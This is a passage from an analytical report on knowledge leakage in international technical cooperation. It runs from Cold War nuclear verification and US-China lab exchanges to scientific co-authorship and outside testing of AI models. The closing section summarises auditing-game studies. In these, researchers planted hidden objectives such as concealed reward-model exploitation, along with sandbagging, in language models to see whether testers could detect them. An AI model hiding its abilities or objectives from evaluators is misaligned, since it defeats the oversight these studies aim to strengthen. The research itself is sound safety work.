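The known attempts to take more were minor. In July 1988 Soviet inspectors opened American crates of personal belongings and found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock. US officials blamed a misunderstanding, and the three Americans responsible did not return to the site. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents. The rules worked despite their presence, which is encouraging for AI safety exchanges where some of a foreign institute's staff may not be disinterested scientists.

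The test could also have revealed a weakness that physical barriers couldn't hide. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, sat in the control room with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists and worried that the bomb would fizzle in front of them, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*. A developer that invites foreign testers to watch an unreleased model runs a similar risk.

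The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) contains the final bargain. For a test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side may use the cable, seismic stations or both. Above 35 kilotons it may inspect conditions at the site, but above 50 it has to choose between that inspection and the cable. Smaller tests usually involve no visits. To keep the cable in use, the protocol makes an exception if a state conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years. The other side may then use the cable on two of that year's largest tests.

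Access thus increases as a test gets closer to the limit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the negotiators found a level of inspection that was enough to deter cheating but still tolerable to the host. An AI agreement could similarly give outside testers deeper access to a model whose early results approach a danger threshold. But AI has no agreed unit of danger comparable to the kiloton.

### A machine that answers yes or no

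In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency's inspectors verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container held the right material. But detailed measurements of the radiation from a warhead component can also reveal its composition and mass, and help an expert work out its design, which neither state would show to an international agency.

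The project's engineers worked on an information barrier, a sealed system of detectors and a computer. The computer reads the full measurement, compares it with agreed limits and displays only the result, for instance as a green or red light. Weapons plutonium contains relatively little of the isotope plutonium-240, so one check is whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. If the true ratio is 0.06, the inspector sees a green light and learns only that it is below 0.1.

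Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and repeated answers can reveal much more. Suppose the inspectors could choose the limit for the component's mass and change it between measurements. Each answer could halve the range of possible masses, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits in advance and restrict how often anyone can ask.

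Both sides must also trust the machine. The host worries that a hidden channel will pass the raw data to the inspectors, while the inspectors worry that a hidden switch will turn the light green whatever is in the container. If the host builds the machine, that settles its own worry but makes the inspectors' worse. Inspectors can test the machine on material of known composition, or choose one of several supposedly identical machines to use and take another apart. These checks make cheating harder but can't rule it out.

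The Initiative ended in 2002 without putting its system into routine use, so it demonstrates a design more than a working arrangement. The design is still attractive for AI. A test program could run inside a developer's own computers, possibly in secure enclaves (protected areas within a processor), with full access to a model's internals, and report to a foreign institute only whether the model had passed. But that result would tell the institute very little about why a model failed, and much of the value of three weeks with a model comes from asking questions that nobody thought of beforehand.

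### Helping to explain a crash

American satellite companies had nothing like an information barrier when they helped investigate failed Chinese launches in the 1990s. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite from the American company Loral crashed shortly after take-off. Insurers wanted an independent review before they covered further launches, so Loral led a committee of Western engineers that examined the Chinese explanation. Hughes, another American manufacturer, had already helped investigate launch failures in 1992 and 1995, and those investigations drew attention to the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch.

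A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, later investigated both companies. The Cox Report of 1999 concluded that they had passed on technical know-how without the required export licences. According to the report, the review of the 1996 crash led Chinese engineers from a mistaken explanation to the real fault in the rocket's guidance system, and Hughes's advice helped them make the fairing more reliable. Space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology, so the committee argued that China could apply these lessons to its missiles.

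According to Hecker, Loral settled with the US government in January 2002 and paid $14 million, while Hughes's penalty was $32 million. The settlements concerned breaches of export rules and are not evidence of how much any Chinese missile improved. That would have been hard to establish even with access to the missiles.

An accident inquiry is meant to explain what went wrong so that it won't happen again, and a good explanation is itself know-how, so nobody had to steal anything in this case. The American companies also had a commercial reason to help, because they wanted to keep launching satellites on Chinese rockets. A narrower review might have told the insurers only whether the Chinese explanation was convincing, but even a "no" would have led the Chinese engineers to look for another cause.

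A close equivalent in AI would be a joint investigation of why a large training run kept collapsing, which could teach a rival how to complete one.

A group of scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for making sweeping claims with too little evidence. Readers could not tell how much China had learned from espionage and how much from open sources, and Hecker reports that the group said "some important and relevant facts are wrong". This criticism weakens the report's estimates of harm but does much less to excuse the companies, whose settlements came later and did not depend on how useful the information had been.

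### The laboratory exchanges with China

By the time the Cox committee reported, it had widened its inquiry from satellites to include the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which had been building links with their Chinese counterparts for two decades. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives an account of those links. He helped to design the programme and regrets its end, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

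The contacts began with visits by physicists in the late 1970s. In 1990 five Americans toured the Chinese test site and other weapons facilities at the invitation of Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist with close ties to his country's bomb programme. Three of the five worked with American foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to visit the Nevada Test Site in return, but the Department of Energy refused.

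A formal programme followed that year. Hecker had proposed starting with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and then moving to more sensitive matters such as weapon safety. But the State Department decided to begin with only nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. Officials from six parts of the government oversaw the exchanges, partly because many in Washington feared espionage. The main joint project was a demonstration in June 1998, near the end of the programme, that showed Chinese officials how to combine guards, sensors and record-keeping to protect nuclear material.

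The Americans got a close look at a weapons establishment that they had known mostly from a distance. They saw primitive facilities and learned that China relied on careful handling to make up for safety features that its weapons lacked. With his hosts' permission, Agnew had brought home rock from the test site so that American scientists could study how explosions there sent tremors through the ground. But while Hecker was visiting the main weapons laboratory in October 1994, China carried out a nuclear test elsewhere without his knowledge.

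China gained better methods for guarding nuclear material, first at civilian sites. Hecker believes it also learned from how American laboratories trained people, checked their computer models and tied experiments to theory, which he thinks interested Chinese visitors more than particular designs did. A good way of organising research stays useful for longer than a weapon design, which dates quickly. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without test explosions.

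Critics of the exchanges could cite this as evidence against them. No classification rule covers the habits of a good laboratory, so a visit can comply with every rule and still help a rival build better weapons. But China also gained from students who returned from American universities, from published research and from its own heavy investment, most of which came after the official exchanges ended. Hecker's account gives no way to separate these influences, so it would be rash to credit the result to a few years of workshops.

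On the public evidence, the theft of secrets was a separate matter. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified design information through espionage, which had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also thought the laboratory contacts could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation, and advised assessing them separately.

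Politicians and the press conflated the two issues. Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist suspected in the espionage investigation. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

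China broke off contact with the laboratories after the Cox Report. When both sides considered starting again in 2004, China wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme. Work with China's civilian institutes did recover and helped secure radioactive material near the sites of the 2008 Olympics.

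After the exchanges ended, Chinese weapons scientists kept working with Russian laboratories, as they had since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons. Their Russian partners apparently cared less about safeguards than the Americans had. The United States also lost one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese programme. Official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security has since broken down again, although experts from both countries were still meeting near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026).

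### Simplicity, control and free conversation

The table compares the five cases on three features that could explain why some leaked more than others.

| Case | What one side gave the other | Who controlled the interface | Could specialists speak freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALs | A simple design idea | The United States | They hardly needed to meet |
| 1988 experiment | One measured quantity, plus agreed data | Both governments, under detailed rules | Within limits, on site |
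| Information barrier | A yes or no | A sealed machine that both must trust | Not through the machine |
| Loral and Hughes | The diagnosis of a complex failure | Mainly the companies | Largely |
| US-China laboratories | Protection methods and research habits | Scientists at first, then US agencies | Widely at first, less later |

Ding's point about simplicity explains the PALs well, but a complex object can still be safe to inspect. Warhead components are among the most complex and secret objects, yet an information barrier can limit what an inspector sees to a green light. The risk depends on the complexity of the knowledge a partner receives. A short crash report may contain more useful engineering than a partner could learn from months beside a fenced-off bomb.

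In 1988, the host controlled where visitors could go, what they could connect and what they could take home, which probably did the most to prevent leaks. The Loral review had no comparable arrangement. The engineers' wish to solve a shared problem was part of the trouble, because they decided for themselves what to explain and nobody responsible for national security checked the explanation first.

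Free conversation is harder to judge because it produced insight as well as leaks. The Americans learned the most about China's weapons programme over dinners and on visits, before oversight became strict. When the agencies took control, the scientists lost those close ties. A government can't simply remove the risky part of such a relationship and keep the rest.

A foreign institute's three weeks with a frontier model could resemble either the 1988 experiment or the Loral inquiry. If the institute runs agreed tests on the developer's machines and takes home only the results, both governments can know fairly well what crosses the border. If its staff help the developer's engineers work out why a safeguard keeps failing, they may learn far more about the danger, but their advice may also improve the model. Separate rules for the two activities would make sense, even during one visit.

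### Where the analogy weakens

Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, and the cases differ in other ways. The Soviet Union was nearly the equal of the United States in nuclear weapons, with 715 test explosions to America's 1,054, and had less to gain from American secrets than China, which had carried out only about 45. That gap in experience might explain the greater worry about China just as well as the way specialists talked does.

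These cases were also selected for how they turned out, so they can't show how often cooperation leaks. Bucknall and colleagues cite PALs and the 1988 experiment as examples of successful cooperation, while the satellite reviews became famous through a scandal. Selecting cases this way misses exchanges that leaked without anyone noticing, as well as uneventful ones that taught both sides a little and harmed nobody.

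A state that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and tests, and Hecker argues that China's short test record limits its warheads even now. A stolen AI model, by contrast, works at once on suitable computers, and further copies cost almost nothing. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and a baggage search like the one that found a box of rocks offers little reassurance that nobody has taken a file.

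The difference is smaller for knowledge of how to train a model. A rival that learns a better training method still needs specialised equipment, skilled people and time to produce a usable model, just as the recipient of a warhead design needs them to build a weapon. Software also gives the host an advantage that was missing in 1988. The teams then had to put their cable next to the bomb, but a foreign tester can question a model from another continent without going near the machines that hold its weights.

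## What studies of scientific exchange show

Scientific exchange has left a much larger record than the nuclear and space cases did. There are millions of papers, and each lists where its authors work, so researchers can count collaborations across borders and measure what changes when governments discourage them.

### Who writes papers with whom

Scientists in the United States and China write more papers together than scientists in any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and remained so in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, though, had no foreign co-author.

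*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a newer study covering AI as a whole, counts pairs of authors instead of papers. A paper by three American and two Chinese scientists contains ten pairs, six of which cross a border. On this measure, China and the United States again had the largest share of international collaboration of any two countries, about 12.4%. Big teams weigh heavily in this count, since a paper with ten authors from each country adds 100 cross-border pairs, while a paper with one from each adds a single pair.

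The ranking doesn't hold for every topic. In research on bias in AI systems, which overlaps with safety, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that the United States had 29 joint papers with the United Kingdom, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and only 13 with China. The papers with China made up about 3% of the 389 that had American authors. With numbers this small, one productive pair of research groups could change the order, but the result suggests that a figure for all of AI may not apply to a particular kind of safety work.

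US-Chinese cooperation in AI has probably passed its peak. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that it was highest in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). She also found that the share of joint papers had fallen, but this does not necessarily mean that anyone stopped working together. If Chinese teams publish twice as much and the number of joint papers stays the same, the joint share of Chinese output halves. Chinese output has grown very quickly, and authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure.

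The United States appears to have more alternatives than China if their partnership ends. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) examined almost two million AI papers and found that in 2017–2021 the United States had significant links with 46 countries, while China had them with 17, mainly neighbours and allies. These counts don't show whether an individual American scientist could replace a Chinese partner with a Canadian one.

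### What happened after 2018

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen, most prominently for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, also began asking universities about grant holders with undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, and 90% of them concerned China.

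In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Their reasons included fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form (84%) and fear that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion (66%).

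These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists in general. The survey did not use a random sample and was commissioned by an association founded in response to one of the prosecutions, so the people most upset by the Initiative had the most reason to reply. Xie and colleagues say the likely biases exaggerate the effect. They are somewhat reassured by two other surveys with similar results, but those could share the same bias. Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave.

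The same researchers tracked departures through changes in the institutions that scientists listed on their papers. By 2018 junior scientists were returning to China at four to five times the 2005–2010 rate, and by 2021 at five to six times that rate in most fields. According to a brief by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who moved went to China. But the number of returning scientists was already rising steeply before the Initiative, and China was offering them money and prestige. Xie and colleagues later extended the analysis to more than 200 million papers, which gives stronger evidence of the trend but doesn't identify its cause.

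Finding the cause requires a comparison group. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of American life scientists. The first was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 who had published with foreign partners in those years, but with none in China up to 2018. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the total research budget, should not explain a difference between them.

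Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation for scientist *i* in year *t* is

log *Y<sub>it</sub>* = β(*China ties<sub>i</sub>* × *after 2018<sub>t</sub>*) + α<sub>i</sub> + ξ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>.

*Y* is the number of papers or citations. The term α<sub>i</sub> absorbs everything permanent about a scientist, such as training, and ξ<sub>t</sub> absorbs whatever happened to all of them in a given year. The error term ε<sub>it</sub> covers the rest. The coefficient β then measures how much worse scientists with Chinese ties did after 2018 than the others. The raw averages show how it works:

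| Citations to a scientist's papers from one year | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists with Chinese ties | 383.8 | 147.4 |
| Scientists with other foreign ties | 114.0 | 47.9 |

Citations fell for both groups, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. If the average for scientists with Chinese ties had fallen at the same rate as the other group's, it would have been about 161. It was 147, roughly 9% lower. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5%. The number of papers barely changed, and biomedical output fell by 2.1%.

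Several details support their explanation. The groups followed similar trends before the investigations. Fields with more US-Chinese collaboration saw larger declines. The decline was no worse at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that scientists reacted to the general climate. They also did not make up for the loss by working with other countries.

The pandemic is harder to rule out as a cause. China's border closures would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners most, so the comparison doesn't cancel out their effect. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019, but papers published that year gather most of their citations later, so the shortfall could still have arisen during the pandemic. Citation counts also can't distinguish weaker research from a growing reluctance to cite it, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A scientist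 who loses a Chinese co-author may also lose that person's colleagues as readers.

The results may not carry over to AI. Some of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had relied on laboratories and machines in China. AI researchers can send each other code, so they might lose less when exchange is restricted, although they also recruit students through contacts abroad.

This research estimates the losses from restricting exchange but not the benefits. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that the programme had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. However, the article is an editorial, and prosecutions are a poor measure of leakage because most know-how passes between scientists legally.

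Fields that suffered more from the investigations grew more slowly in both countries, and the relationship was steeper for China (a slope of 0.53, against 0.34 for the United States). Jia and colleagues conclude that both countries appear to lose. A supporter of restrictions could answer that China seems to lose more, which would matter to a government that cares mainly about its lead. But the correlation across fields is loose, so it is weak support for either claim.

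### The NeurIPS dispute and the university audits

There is less evidence about AI researchers, and it comes mostly from interviews and incidents. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he saw very few collaborations between the two countries and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. These impressions are more pessimistic than the publication counts, perhaps because the counts don't include collaborations that never started.

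In March 2026 a dispute at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, showed how quickly exchange can suffer without any new law. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions. It linked to a database that included companies such as Huawei and was much broader than the organisers later said they had intended. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation called for a boycott on 25 March. On 27 March the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and narrowed the rule.

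The Chinese response lasted longer than the rule. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, and it kept to that position after the apology. One Chinese scientist said that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared submitting would look politically incorrect and harm their careers.

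The Chinese government can also stop people from leaving. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) mentions reports that China had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from going abroad while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. That dispute was about a takeover, so it is weak evidence of how freely Chinese academics can travel.

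American universities have likewise gone further than the rules required. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 of them to audit their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). The audits used a list of 130 foreign organisations, most of them Chinese, and led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and concerned organisations not on the list, according to the Pentagon's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026). It is unclear from the total how many research projects ended, because it also counts Virginia Tech's early closure of a joint undergraduate programme.

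### Microsoft Research Asia

A scientific exchange can strengthen a rival and also benefit everyone else. Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory that Bill Gates set up in 1998, did both. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-source AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite the laboratory as the best-known software example of American ventures that drew on Chinese talent and considerably boosted China's technology industry.

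In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, which solved a problem that had held back the whole field. Adding layers to a neural network should make it more capable, but beyond a certain depth networks became harder to train and performed worse. An ordinary layer takes an input *x* and has to produce an entirely new output, *F*(*x*). A residual layer produces

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*).

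The layer therefore only has to learn a correction, *F*(*x*), to its input. If no correction helps, *F*(*x*) can shrink to zero and the input passes through unchanged, so an extra layer does little harm. This let Kaiming He's team train networks with more than 100 layers, and today's large language models still use the same kind of connection.

The team published the method, so American companies could use it as soon as Chinese ones could, but companies could not share the researchers as easily. Jian Sun, one of the paper's four authors, went on to lead research at Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that the United States later placed under trade restrictions. Kaiming He, another author, moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States.

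Judging whether the laboratory helped or harmed the United States requires knowing what would have happened without it. Its researchers might have emigrated, or built up a Chinese laboratory sooner. Someone else might also have found the method, since a group in Switzerland had published a related design earlier in 2015. The technique seems to have benefited everyone, and much of the training seems to have stayed in China, but co-authorship data can't show which mattered more.

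### How funders and universities screen exchange

Governments have tried to keep useful exchanges while stopping harmful ones. Britain's Trusted Research guidance, from its security agencies, asks academics to check for military links and possible misuse. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, recommended in 2023 that applicants weigh the risks of a foreign partnership case by case, without ruling out whole countries. Both approaches rely heavily on researchers to recognise dangers in their own work.

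The US and Chinese governments also have a science agreement, first signed in 1979. When they renewed it for five years in December 2024, they narrowed it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The agreement covers cooperation between government agencies, so professors in the two countries could still write papers together.

That professor's main concern is more likely to be the funder's rules. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set out a case-by-case scheme in *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024). It acknowledged that foreign governments try to obtain methods and results before publication, but cited advice from JASON, an independent group of scientific advisers, that closing American science off would be a mistake. It told officials to look for ways to approve projects with as little disruption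 as possible.

### An evaluation project under TRUST

Suppose an American professor wants NSF money to work with a Chinese university on testing whether AI agents can break into a simulated company network. The project includes software that lets a model plan an attack, run commands and try again if it fails. The professor also holds an unpaid visiting post at the Chinese university, which is on the Pentagon's list of risky research institutions.

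1. Reviewers first judge the proposal on its scientific merit. TRUST begins only if they like it.
2. Security analysts check whether the project's senior staff hold posts with, or receive support from, organisations on several government lists. The visiting post raises a flag. If the professor had planned only to write papers with the Chinese group, this check might have found nothing.
3. The analysts look for ties that the applicants failed to disclose. The professor declared the visiting post, so they find none.
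4. A team of five or six people, mostly from NSF, considers foreseeable uses of the research that could affect national security. Network attacks give them plenty to discuss, and they can ask security agencies for guidance.
5. NSF and the American university agree on safeguards. The professor gives up the post and reports on progress more often, and the project goes ahead.

A real AI proposal would not have gone through this process in 2025, because the pilot covered only quantum research. Rebecca Keiser, NSF's research security chief, said AI might follow if the pilot succeeded (Zhang, 2024, *Getting to ‘Yes’*).

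Even a team that followed the full process could miss the most sensitive part of the project. It would probably concentrate on the attacks, but the software that helps a model plan and recover from mistakes might also make the model better at ordinary programming. The published steps do not require anyone to check for such a capability externality.

The choice of model matters just as much. If the researchers test a model anyone can download, the partner learns little about American developers. If they test an unreleased model through a developer's private interface, the partner may see abilities that nobody outside the company knows about. The researchers might also switch between the two halfway through, since new models appear every few months. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science adviser, told Keiser he had a similar worry, that applicants might word their proposals to avoid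 scrutiny, so that the worrying features would appear only in annual reports, which get less attention.

In July 2026 NSF announced a much blunter approach in its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It said that safeguards were not sufficient for organisations on US restricted-party lists, and that it planned to ban NSF-funded work with them or their employees during the fiscal year that began in October. Under the ban, the invented project would fail at the first check, but so would a harmless study with the same university of whether chatbots flatter their users. The ban would no longer apply if the Chinese group moved to an unlisted university, even though the attack software would be the same.

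There is a practical case for the ban. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year, and in 2024 Keiser was "very nervous" about examining all its grants individually. A list is quick to check, and an applicant can't avoid it through careful wording. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the policy "commendable and commonsense".

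But the scope of the ban was unclear when NSF announced it. Science magazine, quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), said the ban would reach nearly all Chinese research institutions. The letter did not define "collaboration", and Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warned that the term might cover joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. In September the University of Kentucky told its researchers that NSF seemed to be taking a broad view.

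Applicants would also have to certify compliance, and a false statement could bring penalties under the False Claims Act. In Xie and colleagues' survey, scientists who avoided federal grants most often said they feared legal trouble over a form, so the certificate may well discourage some permitted work too. A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend a similar ban to all federally funded research.

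### What co-authorship misses about leakage

Everyone can read a joint paper once it appears, so its text gives the foreign co-author no lasting advantage. The co-author privately gains an earlier look at the results and some tacit knowledge, such as which attempts failed, but a database of publications records neither.

Researchers also learn from people they never work with. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers science in general, finds that Chinese researchers are far more inclined to cite American work than American researchers are to cite Chinese work. If joint projects stopped, Chinese scientists would presumably keep reading American papers, but American scientists, who show almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, might lose one of their better ways of learning about it. AI could be an exception, since methods from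 Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have already changed industry practice.

The counts also classify authors by where they work. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university is counted as an American author, and if she takes a job in Beijing, she brings her know-how with her without producing a joint paper. Restrictions that lead such scientists to leave could therefore increase this kind of leakage while co-authorship falls. The return figures are consistent with this, although they don't show what the returning scientists knew or how much of it China lacked.

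Publication delays make it difficult to tell whether a restriction is working. The Korea Times reported that Virginia Tech told the Pentagon its recent joint papers with Shandong University came from earlier work and that active collaboration had ended in 2019. A government counting joint papers in 2026 would therefore have counted a partnership that had already ended.

A more useful study would measure how many months passed between American groups publishing a technique and Chinese groups using it, and compare Chinese teams that had an American co-author with similar teams that did not. The difference would estimate how many months sooner collaboration lets a team adopt a technique, which could be compared directly with lead time. The study would still cover only published techniques, and developers of frontier models keep many of their most valuable methods secret.

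## What outside testers learn from closer access

A safety institute can learn only a limited amount about frontier models from published papers, so it has to test the models themselves. To partly measure whether deeper access helps it learn more, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see which testers find it.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full case that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, the known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on asking questions and examining the answers. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. They also see the system only as a whole. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked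 its answer. These are very different findings for a safety institute, because a user who gets past the filter can get any information the model can provide.

With more access, testers can study what a model is able to do even when it refuses a request. Gradients let them search for failures more efficiently than trial and error does, activations may show what knowledge the model holds, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier training had only suppressed. These methods make it possible to find more, but how much more a team would find in a few weeks is uncertain, since a technique that works in a research paper may be little use to a tester with little time.

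### Finding a flaw that someone planted

In an auditing game, one group builds a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Four teams examined a model that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. They had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

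The result fits the case against black-box testing, but it is weak evidence. If access had made no difference and exactly one of four equally good teams had failed, it would still have been the black-box team a quarter of the time. The successful teams also had two advantages, and four teams are too few to show which one mattered. A developer would want to know, because training data, one of the two, does more than the other to help a rival rebuild the model.

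*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a harder game, about models that hide their abilities during tests. This is called sandbagging, and a safety institute that missed it might pass a dangerous model as harmless. The team came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, so the game was also a collaboration between a British institute and an American developer.

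A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they did badly on some tests on purpose, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead. A blue team of three or four people had to say which were which. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations, but could not train them. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

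The activations did help a little. The blue team used linear probes, which combine a model's activations into a single score:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>*.

Each *h* is an activation. Researchers choose the multipliers, *w*, so that deceptive text tends to score higher than honest text. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests and worked better than questioning. But harmless behavior in other models also raised the scores, and the team could not tell which high scores to trust.

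In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question raised every sandbagger to its full ability, and the team found the one it had missed. But the training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team's final score was two out of five, no better than if it had labelled every model a sandbagger.

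This is more encouraging for a safety institute than it looks from the score. An institute can find out what a model can do by training it briefly and measuring the result, without having to prove that the model was hiding its abilities. Testers can also fine-tune a model without holding its weights, so the most useful step in the game was not the one that would reveal the most about how a developer builds its models.

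Taylor and colleagues warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging a model develops on its own. Their tests also had clear right answers, which many real tasks lack. They could not estimate how often each technique works because they had only one blue team and so few models. In an easier practice game, where the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging, questioning alone mostly worked. Deeper access may therefore matter most when someone, or some part of the training, has made a flaw hard to see.

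The false alarms deserve as much attention as the missed sandbagger. If a British institute wrongly told an American company that its model was hiding dangerous abilities, the institute might needlessly delay a release and would probably find it harder to ask for access again.

### When internals add little

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, which limits how much anyone can learn from such games. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models by using four training methods to instil each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery and a preference for Russia's interests. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each comparison it received one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

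| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three black-box tools, which it operated alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tools, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A white-box tool that pushes activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best results came from methods that didn't use the model's internals. Five white-box tools, which do use them, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. The tools often produced false leads, and the auditing agent spent its effort following them. The honesty tool, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

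Closer access did not always give the best results. In one version of the model, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a tool that separates activations into recognisable themes, and in 14 with another that describes activations in words. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

This doesn't prove that internals are useless to testers. The agent received one extra tool at a time, whereas a team with white-box access would have all of them. It also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it had one of the black-box tools, it never used it. Skilled people might get more out of the same activations. But the kind of narrow training used to plant these behaviours may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, internals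 would help even less with a flaw that arose by itself.

Black-box access can also include more than an ordinary chat window allows. For instance, the successful tools let the auditor write the opening of the model's answer or have the model continue raw text. A developer could permit both without revealing the model's activations. On this evidence, an institute should ask for both early, along with enough time to build the software that makes them useful.

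### Checking what a developer claims

The models in these last two experiments were all well behind the frontier. The evidence on frontier models comes from the institutes' own tests, especially those that AISI, a non-American institute, runs on American companies' models. These tests can make a developer's claims more credible, uncover flaws and improve testing methods. The best-known test of 2026 mainly added credibility to the developer's claims.

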